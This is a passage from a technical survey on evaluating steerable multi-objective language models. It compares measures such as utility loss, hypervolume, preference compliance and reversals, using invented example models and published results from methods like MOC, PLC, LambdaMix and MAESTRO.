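The measures in the top two rows don't detect the fault, but the mean inner product halves and the minimum scalarized return falls by two thirds. The preference gap doesn't change, because the highest and lowest scores both drop by 0.4.

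The last row applies the formula for maximum utility loss to s(w) instead of U_S(w). The loss at any weighting is then the sum of U_R(w) − U_S(w), the loss from outcomes the model cannot produce, and U_S(w) − s(w), the loss from outcomes it can produce but didn't return. For the person who wants only helpfulness, 0.1 of the 0.8 arises because B has no outcome as helpful as A's (1.0, 0.5), and 0.7 comes from the control. The split matters because a developer can correct a reversed dial by relabelling it, whereas adding a missing outcome usually takes more training.

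### The lowest score and the largest loss

When its control works, B has a smaller maximum utility loss than A (0.18 versus 0.30), but A has a higher minimum scalarized return (0.70 versus 0.60). Both measures are meant to describe the worst-served stakeholder. They rank the models in opposite order because minimum scalarized return compares that person's score with other people's scores, while maximum utility loss compares it with what the same person could have had.

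Some weightings are simply harder to satisfy than others. The weighted score of any one outcome changes linearly as the weights change, so on a graph against h each outcome is a straight line, and the best attainable score is the upper edge of all the lines. An edge of this kind is convex, which means that it sags between any two of its points or runs straight. In symbols, for two weightings v and w and a mixing proportion t,

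U(tv + (1 − t)w) ≤ t U(v) + (1 − t) U(w).

People who care only about helpfulness or only about harmlessness can each get an outcome specialized for that goal, while a person in between needs one outcome that serves both. The best score available from either model therefore falls from 1.00 to 0.74 at h = 0.6, then climbs back to 1.00. A model that could produce every outcome of A and B, and always returned the best one for the given weighting, would have no utility loss, but its minimum scalarized return would still be 0.74 and its preference gap 0.26. A's lowest score comes at h = 1, where the best available was 1.0, so its whole shortfall was avoidable. B's lowest score, 0.60, comes at h = 0.5, where the best available was 0.75. Someone who reads a low score as bad service would count B's full shortfall of 0.40 from 1.0 against it, although only 0.15 was avoidable.

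The position of the lowest score also depends on the arbitrary zero of each reward model. Subtracting 0.5 from every harmlessness score does not change the responses, but it lowers each model's score at h by 0.5h. The minimum scalarized return becomes 0.20 for A and 0.35 for B, so B now has the higher minimum. The preference gaps also change order, from 0.30 for A and 0.40 for B to 0.80 and 0.55. Maximum utility loss stays at 0.30 and 0.18 because the subtraction affects both terms equally. Expected utility falls by 0.25 for both models, which preserves their order. Changing the *units* of one score can still affect all of these measures, because it changes what every weighting means.

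Lee and colleagues avoid the problem of the zero in training but not in evaluation. In training, an adversary picks the weightings by searching for low weighted scores. It computes these from each response's score relative to the others in the same batch, so the zeros cancel. In evaluation, they calculate the minimum scalarized return and preference gap from the raw scores.

They also warn that a model can achieve a small preference gap by ignoring the weighting, and they recommend reading the gap together with the minimum scalarized return and the front. A model that returns (0.7, 0.7) for every weighting shows why all three are needed. Its minimum scalarized return is 0.70, the same as A's, and its gap is zero. On those two measures it looks better than A, although A serves ten of the eleven weightings better and the last one equally well. Maximum utility loss doesn't separate them either,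 at 0.30 for both. Only the average does, at 0.70 for the constant model and 0.805 for A. The minimum scalarized return and maximum utility loss each depend on a single weighting, so they don't reflect improvements at the others.

### What the epsilon indicator guarantees

The ε indicator, or ε-metric, which was 0.3 for both A and B, can limit the utility loss without a list of weightings. Take a reference outcome and the outcome in the set that comes within ε of it on each objective. Lower the reference outcome by ε on all n objectives at once. The set's outcome is at least as good as this lowered version on everything, so anyone who prefers higher scores likes it at least as much. The straight-line distance between the reference outcome and its lowered version is √(nε²), or ε√n. If a person's utility changes by at most L per unit of distance, their loss is at most

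ε√n · L.

L is the Lipschitz constant of the utility function, a cap on how steeply utility can rise. For a weighted sum, L is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which is at most 1, so the bound for A and B is 0.3 × √2, or about 0.42. This bound is looser than the 0.3 limit for weighted sums, but the general bound also covers curved utility functions.

The bound gives no guarantee for people whose utility jumps at some threshold, such as someone who insists on a harmlessness of at least 3. However small ε is, the bound needs a finite L, and no finite L describes a jump.

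In *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, a study of control tasks, Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022) call the ε indicator highly pessimistic because a set that reproduces almost the entire front exactly still gets a bad value if it misses one point. They also point out that it requires the true front, so it can only be used on test problems whose structure is known. B's ε of 0.3 is pessimistic too. It comes from matching A's (1.0, 0.5) with B's (0.9, 0.2), which is 0.3 worse on harmlessness. A person who puts all the weight on harmlessness would lose the full 0.3 from that substitution, but would choose B's (0.2, 1.0) instead, so the loss is well below 0.3 for every weighted sum.

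Reymond and colleagues also give a less pessimistic measure, which averages the shortfalls over the points of the front. If every point is about equally likely to be somebody's favourite, this average times √n·L is an upper bound on the expected loss. Against the combined outcomes, A's average is 0.10 and B's is 0.17. The equal-likelihood condition fails for these models, because the compromise (0.8, 0.7) is the sole favourite at only one of the eleven weightings. Reymond and colleagues describe ε as a shortfall, but their printed formula uses the largest absolute difference, so a surplus also counts as distance. With that formula, A's average doubles to 0.20 and B's stays at 0.17.

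### Which weightings, and how many

Expected utility needs a distribution of weightings, and Hayes and colleagues say the measure is not meaningful without a good one. In their dam example they used a uniform distribution over weighted sums, the same one they had used to train a rival algorithm. Using eleven evenly spaced weightings is a similar choice, and the ranking of A and B depends on it. If the four most cautious weightings count twice, perhaps because the users are schools, A's expected utility falls to 0.781 and B's rises to 0.808, which puts B ahead.

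The number of weightings can have the same effect. With only three, at h = 0, 0.5 and 1, A averages 0.817 and B averages 0.833. Two of the three are at the ends of the range, and B does well at the cautious end. Averaging over the whole range of h gives 0.800 for A and 0.764 for B. The eleven-point ladder gives averages close to these but still puts slightly too much weight on the ends.

To calculate maximum utility loss, an evaluator needs to know which weightings to consider, but not how common each one is. A coarse grid can miss the weighting with the largest loss. With three weightings, B's maximum loss appears to be 0.15. With eleven it is 0.18, and the true maximum is 0.186, at h = 3/7, where B's best outcome switches from (0.9, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.6). When stakeholders choose from a fixed list of outcomes, an evaluator can find the exact maximum by checking the weightings where the preferred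 outcome changes.

Kim and colleagues point out that evenly spaced weightings are also too sparse near the edges. With steps of 0.1, a person at (0.95, 0.05) may get a model built for (0.9, 0.1), which doubles the weight on their second objective. Kim and colleagues therefore use a grid whose steps shrink in proportion to the weight as it approaches zero, down to a fixed minimum.

They also prove that a model built for one weighting serves nearby weightings almost as well as possible. Suppose each of a person's weights differs by at most d from the weight the model was built for, and let M be the largest total of absolute scores that any outcome can have. The difference in weights changes any outcome's weighted score by at most dM. The outcome the person receives can therefore lose up to dM in value, and the one they would have preferred can gain up to dM, so they lose at most 2dM. For the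 combined outcomes of A and B, M is 1.5. With steps of 0.1, nobody is more than 0.05 from a tested weighting, so the loss is at most 0.15.

This guarantee holds only if the person receives the outcome tested at the neighbouring weighting. It does not hold for a single steerable model, because requesting h = 0.45 produces new responses, which may be worse than those at both 0.4 and 0.5. Only testing the model at 0.45 can show whether they are.

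### People who do not judge by weighted sums

All the utilities of A and B so far are weighted sums. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, describe two problems with them. For some weightings, several outcomes tie, so the target is ambiguous, and a small change in the weights can then cause a large jump in the outcome. B has this problem at h = 0.5. The best outcome is (0.6, 0.6) at 0.49 and (0.2, 1.0) at 0.51, so a change of 0.02 in h removes two thirds of the helpfulness. A user would notice this immediately, but expected utility hardly changes because the two outcomes have almost the same weighted score there.

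Kubo and colleagues replace the weighted sum with a smoothed version of the Tchebycheff utility. The unsmoothed version multiplies each score's shortfall from an ideal value by that score's weight, and judges an answer by the largest result, where lower is better. In the hunting example, the list with a single line about licences scored 4 on harmlessness and 7.5 on helpfulness, and no weighted sum selected it. With an ideal of 9 on both scores and weights of 0.2 on harmlessness and 0.8 on helpfulness, the largest weighted shortfall is 1.2 for this answer, 1.4 for the plain list, 1.6 for the list with advice and 6.4 for the refusal, so the list with the licence line ranks first. Under the weighted sum with the same weights, the plain list ranks first with 7.6, and the list with the licence line scores 6.8.

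Utility measures can therefore reward outcomes in the dents of a front if the evaluator uses a utility function that selects them. Kubo and colleagues prove that each weighting with no zero weights has exactly one best outcome under their utility, and that this outcome changes continuously with the weights as long as every weight stays above some positive minimum. The proof covers problems small enough to list every state and action, and their experiments use control tasks, not language models. The ideal values are also usually unknown and must be estimated. *UC-MOA* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) takes a related approach to language models, conditioning them on utility functions because existing methods may not represent complex trade-offs adequately.

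When utility is curved or has jumps, the result can depend on whether scores are averaged before or after applying it, whereas the order makes no difference to weighted sums. Suppose a model gives the plain list to half the prompts and the list with advice to the other half. It averages 4 on harmlessness and 8 on helpfulness, which is better than the list with the licence line. That average satisfies a person who needs a harmlessness of at least 3, but the same person would reject half of the answers, which score 2 on harmlessness. Hayes and colleagues distinguish the utility of average results from the average utility of single results. They give medical treatment as a case for the latter, since patients live with their own outcome and not with the average. The eleven-point test averages over the prompts first, so it can hide repeated failures from someone with a minimum standard.

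### What counts as the best attainable

Maximum utility loss requires a reference set, which the evaluator must choose because nobody knows the true front of a language model. MORL-Baselines' *Performance indicators* documents a function for this measure in a software library for multi-objective reinforcement learning. The evaluator gives the function a reference set and a finite list of weightings, and it uses the weighted sum unless the evaluator provides another utility. Changing any of these inputs can change the result.

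Hayes and colleagues suggest combining the final outcomes of all the methods under comparison, as in the table for A and B. Ignoring measurement error, this understates the true loss, because every outcome in the combined set is attainable and no method may have found the best ones. If all the methods serve a weighting badly, they all show a small loss for that weighting.

Adding a poor model to the comparison doesn't change any losses, because it is never anyone's best choice. This is true of the third model that scores (−1, −1), which reversed the order of A and B under one rule for hypervolume. Adding a model that is very good at one thing can still change the ranking. If the third model instead scores (1.3, 0.1), which is helpful but unsafe, the person who cares only about helpfulness loses 0.30 with A and 0.40 with B. A's maximum loss remains 0.30 and B's rises from 0.18 to 0.40, which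 puts A ahead. This change reflects real information, since the third model shows that more helpfulness was possible than either A or B delivered.

Noise has the opposite effect to a missing outcome. As with hypervolume, scores inflated by chance can make a combined reference set look better than anything attainable. Hayes and colleagues recommend evaluating the policies in a set separately and thoroughly before selecting one. For a language model, this means scoring the reference outcomes again on fresh prompts.

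Loss can also be measured against separately trained models. Lee and colleagues treat MORLHF, which trains one model per weighting, as an oracle under ideal conditions. Their single model matched or exceeded MORLHF on the assistant tasks, so a loss measured against MORLHF would be zero or negative at some weightings. A negative loss means that MORLHF did not reach the highest attainable utility.

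No study of a steerable language model appears to report maximum utility loss under that name. The minimum scalarized return and preference gap of Lee and colleagues are substitutes in the sense that they look for the worst-served weighting, but neither compares it with what was possible there. The approximation gap of Kim and colleagues is closer. They call a small collection of models adequate if, for every weighting w, at least one model in it scores

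at least (1 − ε) × best(w) − δ,

where best(w) is the highest score attainable at w, ε is a tolerated proportional loss (unrelated to the ε indicator) and δ a tolerated absolute loss. When ε is zero, δ is an upper limit on the maximum utility loss.

Their method, PALM, builds such a collection without training a model for every weighting on its grid. It estimates the highest score that could be attained at each weighting, trains a new model only where the existing ones may fall too far below that estimate, and can then remove redundant models. Kim and colleagues tested the collections on weightings not used to build them, and the gaps were generally smaller than for collections of the same size built from evenly spaced or random weightings.

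The gap differs from a user's loss in two ways. First, the true optimum is out of reach, so Kim and colleagues measure against the best their training procedure can achieve, and a weak procedure sets a low standard. Second, their score can include a penalty for moving away from the original model. This penalty helps keep training stable but doesn't benefit the user, so a model can come close to the best penalized score while being noticeably less helpful or harmless to its user than another model would have been.

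## Controlled comparisons of steerable models by hypervolume and spread

Studies of steerable language models seldom measure utility loss, so most evidence about which methods work comes from hypervolume and measures of how widely outcomes spread. The most useful studies are controlled comparisons, in which researchers run several methods on the same prompts and score the responses with the same reward models.

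### Training for hypervolume directly

*Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) made hypervolume a training goal as well as a measure. Its method, HaM, trains several policies, five by default, to jointly cover as much area as possible. Nobody supplies a weighting in training or in use. Instead, people choose a policy by reading the outputs of each. The policies share one network and differ only in the final layer, so five take up little more space than one.

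HaM learns from existing responses that reward models have already scored between 0 and 1. For each policy θ and objective j, it computes

L_j(θ) = the average of r_j(x, y) · log p(y | x; θ),

where p is the probability that the policy gives to response y. A policy therefore does well on harmlessness by making harmless responses likely. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so HaM rescales each value to max((L_j + z)/z, 0), with a constant z that the developer picks. Each policy now has a pair of numbers between 0 and 1, which defines a rectangle. For two policies, HaM adds the areas of both rectangles and subtracts their overlap.

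Two policies at (0.6, 0.6) cover an area of 0.36. If one moves to (0.8, 0.4) and the other to (0.4, 0.8), they cover 0.32 + 0.32 − 0.16 = 0.48. The two scores at each point add up to 1.2, so an evenly weighted sum would not reward this separation. The constant z acts as the reference point, because a policy with L_j = −z gets zero. A large z therefore favours extreme policies, as a distant reference point does. The exact calculation also requires much more computation as the number of policies grows, because it has a term for every non-empty subset of them, or 31 terms for five policies and 1,023 for ten.

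Mukherjee and colleagues compared HaM with Rewards-in-Context and with five models trained separately on weighted sums. They used OPT models with 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters, the HH-RLHF data, and two GPT-2-based reward models, one for harmlessness and one for helpfulness. They reported which fronts dominated others but gave no hypervolume values. On harmlessness and helpfulness, HaM dominated both baselines in one of three tests, only the weighted-sum models in another, and neither in the third. On harmlessness and humour, it dominated both in every test.

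These results do not show whether HaM achieved the largest hypervolume. HaM maximizes an area computed from the likelihoods of old responses, whereas the comparison uses reward scores for new ones. The plotted fronts also mix differences between policies with differences between prompts. Mukherjee and colleagues sorted 200 test prompts into clusters and plotted a point for each policy on each cluster. Innocent and dangerous questions tend to get different scores, so a single policy would produce a spread of points while giving users no choice.

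### Comparing methods at the same weightings

He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF prompts with their own method, Multi-Objective Control (MOC), and three others, then scored the responses with GPT-2 reward models. Each point in their comparison corresponds to a weighting. The results for harmlessness and helpfulness were as follows.

| Method | Weightings | Hypervolume | Mean distance between points | Kendall's tau |
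|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 11 | 10.22 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 11 | 9.26 | 1.36 | 0.91 |
| MORLHF | 5 | 9.05 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Rewarded Soups | 11 | 8.91 | 1.02 | 0.96 |

MOC leads or ties on every measure. The order of the others is less certain because MORLHF has only five points. Six more might have lifted its hypervolume above that of Rewards-in-Context, which is only 2% higher. Having fewer points also probably inflates MORLHF's mean distance. If its scores moved evenly from one end of the range to the other, its five weightings would give a mean distance 20% larger than the full eleven would. Correcting for this lowers its mean distance to roughly 0.9, below that of Rewarded Soups.

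A later table lists a hypervolume of 3.75 for MODPO. He et al. trained MODPO only for an even weighting, so this figure is the area of one rectangle and is weak evidence of how a full MODPO family would compare with MOC.

They also trained MOC without its weighted-sum reward or without its penalty for straying from the weighting, this time starting from Qwen2.5-7B. With both parts, it had a hypervolume of 10.9 and a tau of 0.96. Without the penalty, these fell to 6.3 and 0.56, and without the weighted sum, to 1.9 and 0.02. Removing either part worsened both the hypervolume and the order of the outcomes.

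One of their simulated tasks suggests why a weighted sum alone can give poor control. An agent divides its time between fishing and gathering wood, and the best attainable totals lie on the straight line fish + wood = 100. Agents trained on a weighted sum mostly pursued one of the two. He and colleagues count this as a failure to follow the weighting, but the highest weighted sum is at one end of that line for every weighting except the even one. The agent therefore fails only someone who wanted a mixture, since a person who values fish and wood at fixed rates loses nothing.

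With humour as a third objective, MOC's hypervolume was 50.3, almost twice the 27.6 of Rewards-in-Context. But the tau between an objective's weight and its score was 0.83 for harmlessness, 0.65 for humour and only 0.51 for helpfulness. Even a perfect model might not reach 1, because the weightings also change the balance between the other two objectives, which can affect helpfulness. Still, users who relied on the helpfulness weight would get less predictable results than they might expect from the hypervolume.

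The language-model tables give one value per method and don't show how much results vary across training runs. He and colleagues averaged results over five random seeds for a simulated task with six objectives. Without similar repeats for the language models, the gap of about 1 between MOC and Rewards-in-Context in the first table is hard to judge.

### The cosine between weighting and scores

Tan and colleagues proposed Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), which tries to keep training from stalling when a gain on one objective cancels a loss on another. PLC multiplies the losing objective's penalty by 2σ(−S/τ), where S is the weighted gain on the other objectives, σ is the logistic function, and τ controls how sharply the multiplier falls. The multiplier is 1 when S is zero and approaches 0 as S grows, so training can continue through a temporary loss on one objective if the others gain enough.

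The PLC experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, trained on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, again with GPT-2 reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness. They compared PLC with methods including Rewarded Soups, Rewards-in-Context and GAPO, which uses updates chosen to improve every objective at once. On BeaverTails, in a chart labelled humour and helpfulness rather than harmlessness and helpfulness, PLC's hypervolume was 31.7% higher than Rewards-in-Context's, and its maximum spread, a combined measure of the range on each objective, was 1.4 against 0.6.

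PLC also had the best inverted generational distance, but this adds little evidence. Tan and colleagues report that PLC's front encloses all the others. Their pooled reference front would therefore consist only of PLC's points, and PLC would automatically score zero.

The measure that they add for control is preference compliance, the average cosine between each weighting wᵢ and the pair of scores yᵢ that the model obtains for it:

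PC = (1/N) Σ (wᵢ · yᵢ) / (‖wᵢ‖ ‖yᵢ‖).

The cosine is 1 when the scores point in the same direction as the weighting, 0 when the two are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. High cosines are easy to get because weightings with no negative entries all point in broadly similar directions. A model that ignores the weighting and always gets the same positive score on both objectives has a compliance of 0.90 at the six weightings that Tan and colleagues used for their fronts, so PLC's compliance of above 0.9 on BeaverTails doesn't by itself show close control.

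The cosine also doesn't measure how high the scores are. In the table below, which lists helpfulness before harmlessness, A and B are the invented models from the earlier sections, and C is a much worse model whose scores are always 0.3 times the weighting.

| Model | Helpfulness only | Even weighting | Harmlessness only | Hypervolume from (0, 0) | Mean weighted score | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
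| A | (1.0, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.7) | (0.8, 0.7) | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| B | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.2, 1.0) | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| C | (0.3, 0) | (0.15, 0.15) | (0, 0.3) | 0.02 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Ranking the three models by compliance reverses their order by hypervolume. C scores perfectly on compliance, although everyone would be better off with A or B.

A more serious problem is that the cosine between the average rewards and the preference weights depends on the zero point of each reward model. In Tan and colleagues' results for an even weighting on HH-RLHF, PLC averaged 0.18 on harmlessness and 1.93 on helpfulness, while Rewards-in-Context averaged −0.10 and 1.42. PLC is better on both, and its cosine is higher, at 0.77 compared with 0.66. Adding 1 to every harmlessness score changes no response, but the cosines become 0.972 for PLC and 0.976 for Rewards-in-Context, which reverses the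 ranking. Changing the units of one reward model also changes the cosine.

Compliance detects a reversed control, which hypervolume misses. When B's control is reversed, compliance falls from 0.99 to 0.47. The mean weighted score also detects the reversal, and it reflects how high the scores are, so it is better for users who judge by weighted sums. The cosine suits someone who wants a particular mixture, but only if the evaluator can justify the zero point and units of both scores.

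### High scores on a poorly spread front

Developers can also steer a model without training it. *MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) compares prompting and other training-free methods with methods that train for each objective. The objectives tested were helpfulness and humour, so the results bear only indirectly on harmlessness. The test used HH-RLHF data, two reward models and weightings in steps of 0.2, and the trained methods started from Qwen3-8B.

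The trained methods, including MORLHF and Rewards-in-Context, produced smooth, well-spread fronts but generally lower scores. A plain prompt that stated the preferences and their weights scored well, as did OPAD, which strengthens the effect of such a prompt while the model writes. But the outcomes of both were poorly distributed along the front, so changing the weights gave the user limited control. Luo and colleagues suggest that a model has difficulty capturing the relative importance of several preferences when they are all in one prompt.

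The evidence is a plot of the fronts, without hypervolumes. A single hypervolume would be a poor substitute for the plot here, because the choice of reference point could determine whether a tight group of high-scoring outcomes gets a larger hypervolume than a wide front.

Luo and colleagues' own method, MATO, had a better front than the other training-free methods. For each next token (a word or part of a word), it computes the model's probabilities under a separate prompt for each objective. It multiplies these together, each raised to the power of the objective's weight, and then refines the result. MATO also adjusts the weights as the response grows, so that an objective that has fallen behind counts for more:

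new weight of k ∝ (user's weight of k) · exp(−R_k/τ),

where R_k estimates how well the text so far serves objective k, and τ limits how far the weights can move from the user's.

This adjustment can work against the user. Suppose someone gives humour a weight of 0.2 and helpfulness 0.8, and the text so far has R = 0 for humour and R = 2 for helpfulness. With τ = 1, which Luo and colleagues used, humour's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.65. The correction keeps humour from being neglected, but this user wanted humour to come second. MATO also takes about 0.16 seconds per token, against 0.05 for MORLHF and Rewards-in-Context, although it avoids the 144 hours of training that MORLHF took.

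### Range, choices and reversals

Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, report several simple measures of control alongside hypervolume. Their method, LambdaMix, adds one adapter per objective to a fixed language model. An adapter is a small set of trainable changes to the model's parameters. For a weighting (λ₁, λ₂), each layer uses

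W(λ) = W₀ + c(λ₁D₁ + λ₂D₂),

where W₀ holds the original parameters, D₁ and D₂ are the adapters' changes, and c is a constant. Rewarded Soups mixes parameters in a similar way, but its parts train separately. LambdaMix trains both adapters together, on responses that the mixed model writes. For each prompt and weighting, it samples a group of responses, standardizes each reward within the group, and favours the responses with the best weighted total.

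Karouzos and Aletras tested four base models on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts at eleven weightings. A 7-billion-parameter reward model scored helpfulness, and a matching cost model, with its sign reversed, scored harmlessness. They averaged one response per test prompt. Besides hypervolume, they report

- the number of distinct non-dominated points
- the span of each objective, which is its highest average score minus its lowest
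- reversals, the number of steps between neighbouring weightings at which an objective's weight rises but its average score falls.

On Qwen3.5-9B, the strongest baseline by hypervolume was prompt conditioning, which trains the model to respond to a weighting in the prompt.

| Measure | LambdaMix | Prompt conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 0.874 | 0.776 |
| Non-dominated points, out of 11 | 10 | 5 |
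| Span of helpfulness | 1.93 | 0.30 |
| Span of harmlessness | 1.98 | 0.38 |
| Helpfulness reversals, out of 10 steps | 1 | 3 |
| Harmlessness reversals, out of 10 steps | 0 | 2 |

All the measures favour LambdaMix, but its hypervolume is only 13% higher, while its spans are more than five times as wide. With a weight of 0.4 on helpfulness, LambdaMix scored 5.50 on helpfulness and 8.62 on harmlessness. No baseline scored above 5.44 on helpfulness or 8.49 on harmlessness at any setting. This one LambdaMix outcome therefore dominates every baseline outcome, and a model fixed at that setting would have a larger hypervolume than any baseline's whole set from any valid reference point. Since a model that can't be steered would also have the highest hypervolume, the evidence that steering has an effect comes from the other measures.

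A model can widen its span by getting worse. If B's outcome for people who care only about harmlessness changed from (0.2, 1.0) to (0, 1.0), the span of helpfulness would grow from 0.7 to 0.9 and nobody would benefit. Span also depends on the units of each reward model, so it can only be used to compare methods scored by the same reward model.

The count of non-dominated points doesn't depend on units, but it treats nearly identical points as separate choices. If a model ignores the weighting, independent noise on the two scores would still leave about three of eleven points non-dominated on average. Prompt conditioning's five points are only about two more than that baseline, while LambdaMix's ten are far above it.

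With two objectives and weighted sums, every genuine reversal means that at least one weighting did not receive the best outcome the model could produce for it. Suppose that raising the weight on harmlessness moves the model from outcome p to a less harmless outcome q. If q is no more helpful than p, then p dominates it, and the person with the higher weight should have received p. If q is more helpful, it gives up some harmlessness for helpfulness. If that trade is worthwhile for the person with the higher weight, it is even more worthwhile for the person with the lower weight, who should have received q. If it is not, the person with the higher weight should have received p.

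Noise also produces reversals, so the qualification "genuine" matters. A model whose scores vary only by chance would show about five reversals in ten steps for each objective. Prompt conditioning shows three for one objective and two for the other, which is only somewhat better. This fits its narrow spans, because small random errors can easily reverse small steps. LambdaMix probably has fewer reversals partly because its steps are larger.

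Reversals and Kendall's tau can also disagree. Suppose one model's scores at eleven rising weights have the ranks 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. It has only one reversal, but its tau is −0.09 because the drop puts many distant pairs in the wrong order. A second model with the ranks 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, 8, 7, 10, 9, 11 has five reversals, yet its tau is 0.82. A user who makes small adjustments will notice the second model's frequent reversals, whereas someone who makes one large change will do worse with the first. Neither measure shows how large the drops in score are.

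Tan and colleagues give an example of what such a drop can look like, in which a user asks whether flight attendants need special training. PLC's answers are longer and more detailed at w₁ = 0.6 and 0.7 than at 0.1, which they present as the effect of a rising helpfulness weight. At 0.9, the model replies that it doesn't understand the question. One prompt isn't enough to establish a reversal in the average score, but a user who raised the weight to 0.9 for a fuller answer would have received no answer at all.

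### How far the rankings carry over

A controlled comparison supports a ranking of methods under the conditions tested, and changing just the base model can alter that ranking. LambdaMix had the highest hypervolume on all three Qwen models, but on Olmo 3 7B a method that routes between separately trained adapters beat it. MOC came first in the comparison by He and colleagues, but on Qwen3.5-9B its hypervolume was lower than that of prompt conditioning. Karouzos and Aletras had adapted MOC to their own training setup, so the difference may come from the adaptation, the base model or the data.

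Researchers who propose a method usually run the comparison themselves, and they know their own method best, so large, consistent leads are more convincing than small ones. Repeated training runs would help show which leads are consistent, but the ± values that Tan and colleagues report measure variation between test prompts, so they don't show whether a second training run would give the same ranking.

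Hypervolume values can't be compared between studies, and sometimes not even within one paper. For humour and helpfulness, He and colleagues report a hypervolume of 6.7 for Rewards-in-Context on the weightings used in training and more than 16 on four groups of new weightings. They warn against comparing these results because the new weightings cover less of the front. That would normally lower the hypervolume, so the increase more likely comes from a different reference point or scale.

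A clear win on hypervolume also doesn't guarantee a better answer at each weighting. On Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix has an outcome that beats each baseline outcome on both scores, but a person with a particular weighting may not receive that one. For example, the reversed version of B can produce (0.6, 0.6), so its set of outcomes dominates a model with no dial that always scores (0.55, 0.55). Yet a person who cares only about helpfulness gets 0.2 from the reversed model and 0.55 from the model with no dial.

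## Experiments in which a good overall score hides a badly served weighting

Other models, like the invented models A and B, can score well overall and still serve somebody poorly. Lee and colleagues compared five methods on two overall measures (hypervolume and mean inner product) and two worst-case measures (minimum scalarized return and preference gap), averaging each over five random seeds. Their own method, MAESTRO, is meant to raise the lowest scores by changing the weightings during training.

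### Why the training weightings matter

Developers of a single steerable model pair each training prompt with a weighting, usually drawn from a fixed distribution. A common choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which produces non-negative weights that sum to one. *COS-DPO* (2024) describes a method that uses it. With two objectives, the distribution has two parameters, and their size determines where the weightings fall.

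| Parameters | Where most weightings fall | Chance of a harmlessness weight below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | Near the ends | 20% |
| (1, 1) | Evenly across the range | 10% |
| (5, 5) | Near the middle | 0.09% |

Training then maximizes the average weighted score over this distribution. The distribution affects which weightings fall short of their best outcome, because one set of parameters has to serve every weighting after limited training. If one model could reach the best outcome at every weighting, the distribution would hardly matter, because that model would have the highest average under any distribution.

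Lee and colleagues prove that an average can favour neglect. Suppose a share ε of the training weightings is hard to serve and already has the lowest scores. A change to the model raises the score by Δ at all the other weightings and lowers it by Δ at the hard ones. The average changes by

(1 − ε)Δ − εΔ = (1 − 2ε)Δ,

which is positive whenever ε is below one half. With ε = 0.1 and Δ = 0.2, the average rises by 0.16 while the lowest score falls by 0.2.

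Developers can't just sample the hard weightings more often, because they don't know in advance which ones are hard. Lee and colleagues trained models on HH-RLHF with each of the three distributions in the table. For harmlessness and helpfulness, (5, 5) gave the best front of the three. For humour and helpfulness, it gave the worst, and the front shrank to a small part of the range. The harmlessness and helpfulness result is surprising because, under (5, 5), the model almost never trains on a weighting near either end. It apparently applied what it learned from the middle weightings to those near the ends, so how often a weighting appears in training doesn't by itself determine how well the model serves it.

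Other developers have had similar trouble. Lee and colleagues note that MO-ODPO, another method that puts the weighting in the prompt, performed best with a parameter of 1.0 on one benchmark and 0.7 on another. Karouzos and Aletras train LambdaMix with a schedule instead of a fixed distribution, starting at the even weighting and widening the range as training goes on. Varying its adapter mixture and reward weights together gave wider score ranges than varying either alone.

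### Training against a shifting distribution

MAESTRO changes the distribution in response to the model's results. Its objective is

max over θ, min over α, of the average of s(w) for w drawn from Dirichlet(α),

where θ stands for the model's parameters, α for the parameters of the distribution, and s(w) for the weighted score that the model gets when it is asked for w. The distribution moves towards weightings with low scores, and the model trains to raise them.

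Training starts with α = (1, 1) and alternates between two updates. To update the distribution, MAESTRO draws eight weightings, generates a response for each, and replaces every reward with approximately its rank among the eight. This stops a reward model with larger numbers from dominating. It then adjusts each parameter by

αᵢ ← αᵢ · exp(−η gᵢ),

where gᵢ estimates how fast the average weighted total would rise as αᵢ grows, and η is the step size. If weightings near the middle do worst, both parameters grow and the distribution narrows around the middle. If weightings that favour harmlessness do worst, the harmlessness parameter grows relative to the other. To update the model, MAESTRO draws 64 weightings from the new distribution and applies ordinary reinforcement learning to their weighted rewards.

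Training only on the worst weighting would be unstable, because the target would jump whenever a different weighting became the worst. A distribution spreads training over nearby weightings. Lee and colleagues also cap each of the distribution's parameters at 100, so even a distribution centred on the middle keeps a standard deviation of about 0.035 in the weights.

The method directs training toward weightings with low scores, rather than those where the model falls furthest short of the best attainable score. Even the best attainable score is usually low for a weighting in the middle, so that weighting can attract training when the model already serves it as well as possible. Lee and colleagues found that their model's weighted scores were far higher at the two ends than near the middle, which they take as a sign that training concentrates on real conflicts between objectives. But the model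 could fall further short for a person at one end, and that person's weighting could still attract little training.

### Four wins on harmlessness and helpfulness

The table gives the results on BeaverTails prompts. Bone Soups is a variant of Rewarded Soups that trains its two models on skewed mixtures of the objectives (here 0.7 to 0.3) and corrects for the skew when it averages their parameters. The last column adds the preference gap to the minimum scalarized return, which gives each method's score at the weighting it serves best.

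| Method | Hypervolume | Mean inner product | Minimum scalarized return | Preference gap | Highest weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.590 | 1.320 | 0.760 | 1.161 | 1.921 |
| Bone Soups | 9.475 | 1.124 | 0.407 | 2.003 | 2.410 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.790 | 0.976 | 0.293 | 2.032 | 2.325 |
| Panacea | 7.717 | 0.766 | 0.315 | 1.245 | 1.560 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.603 | 0.828 | 0.024 | 2.162 | 2.186 |

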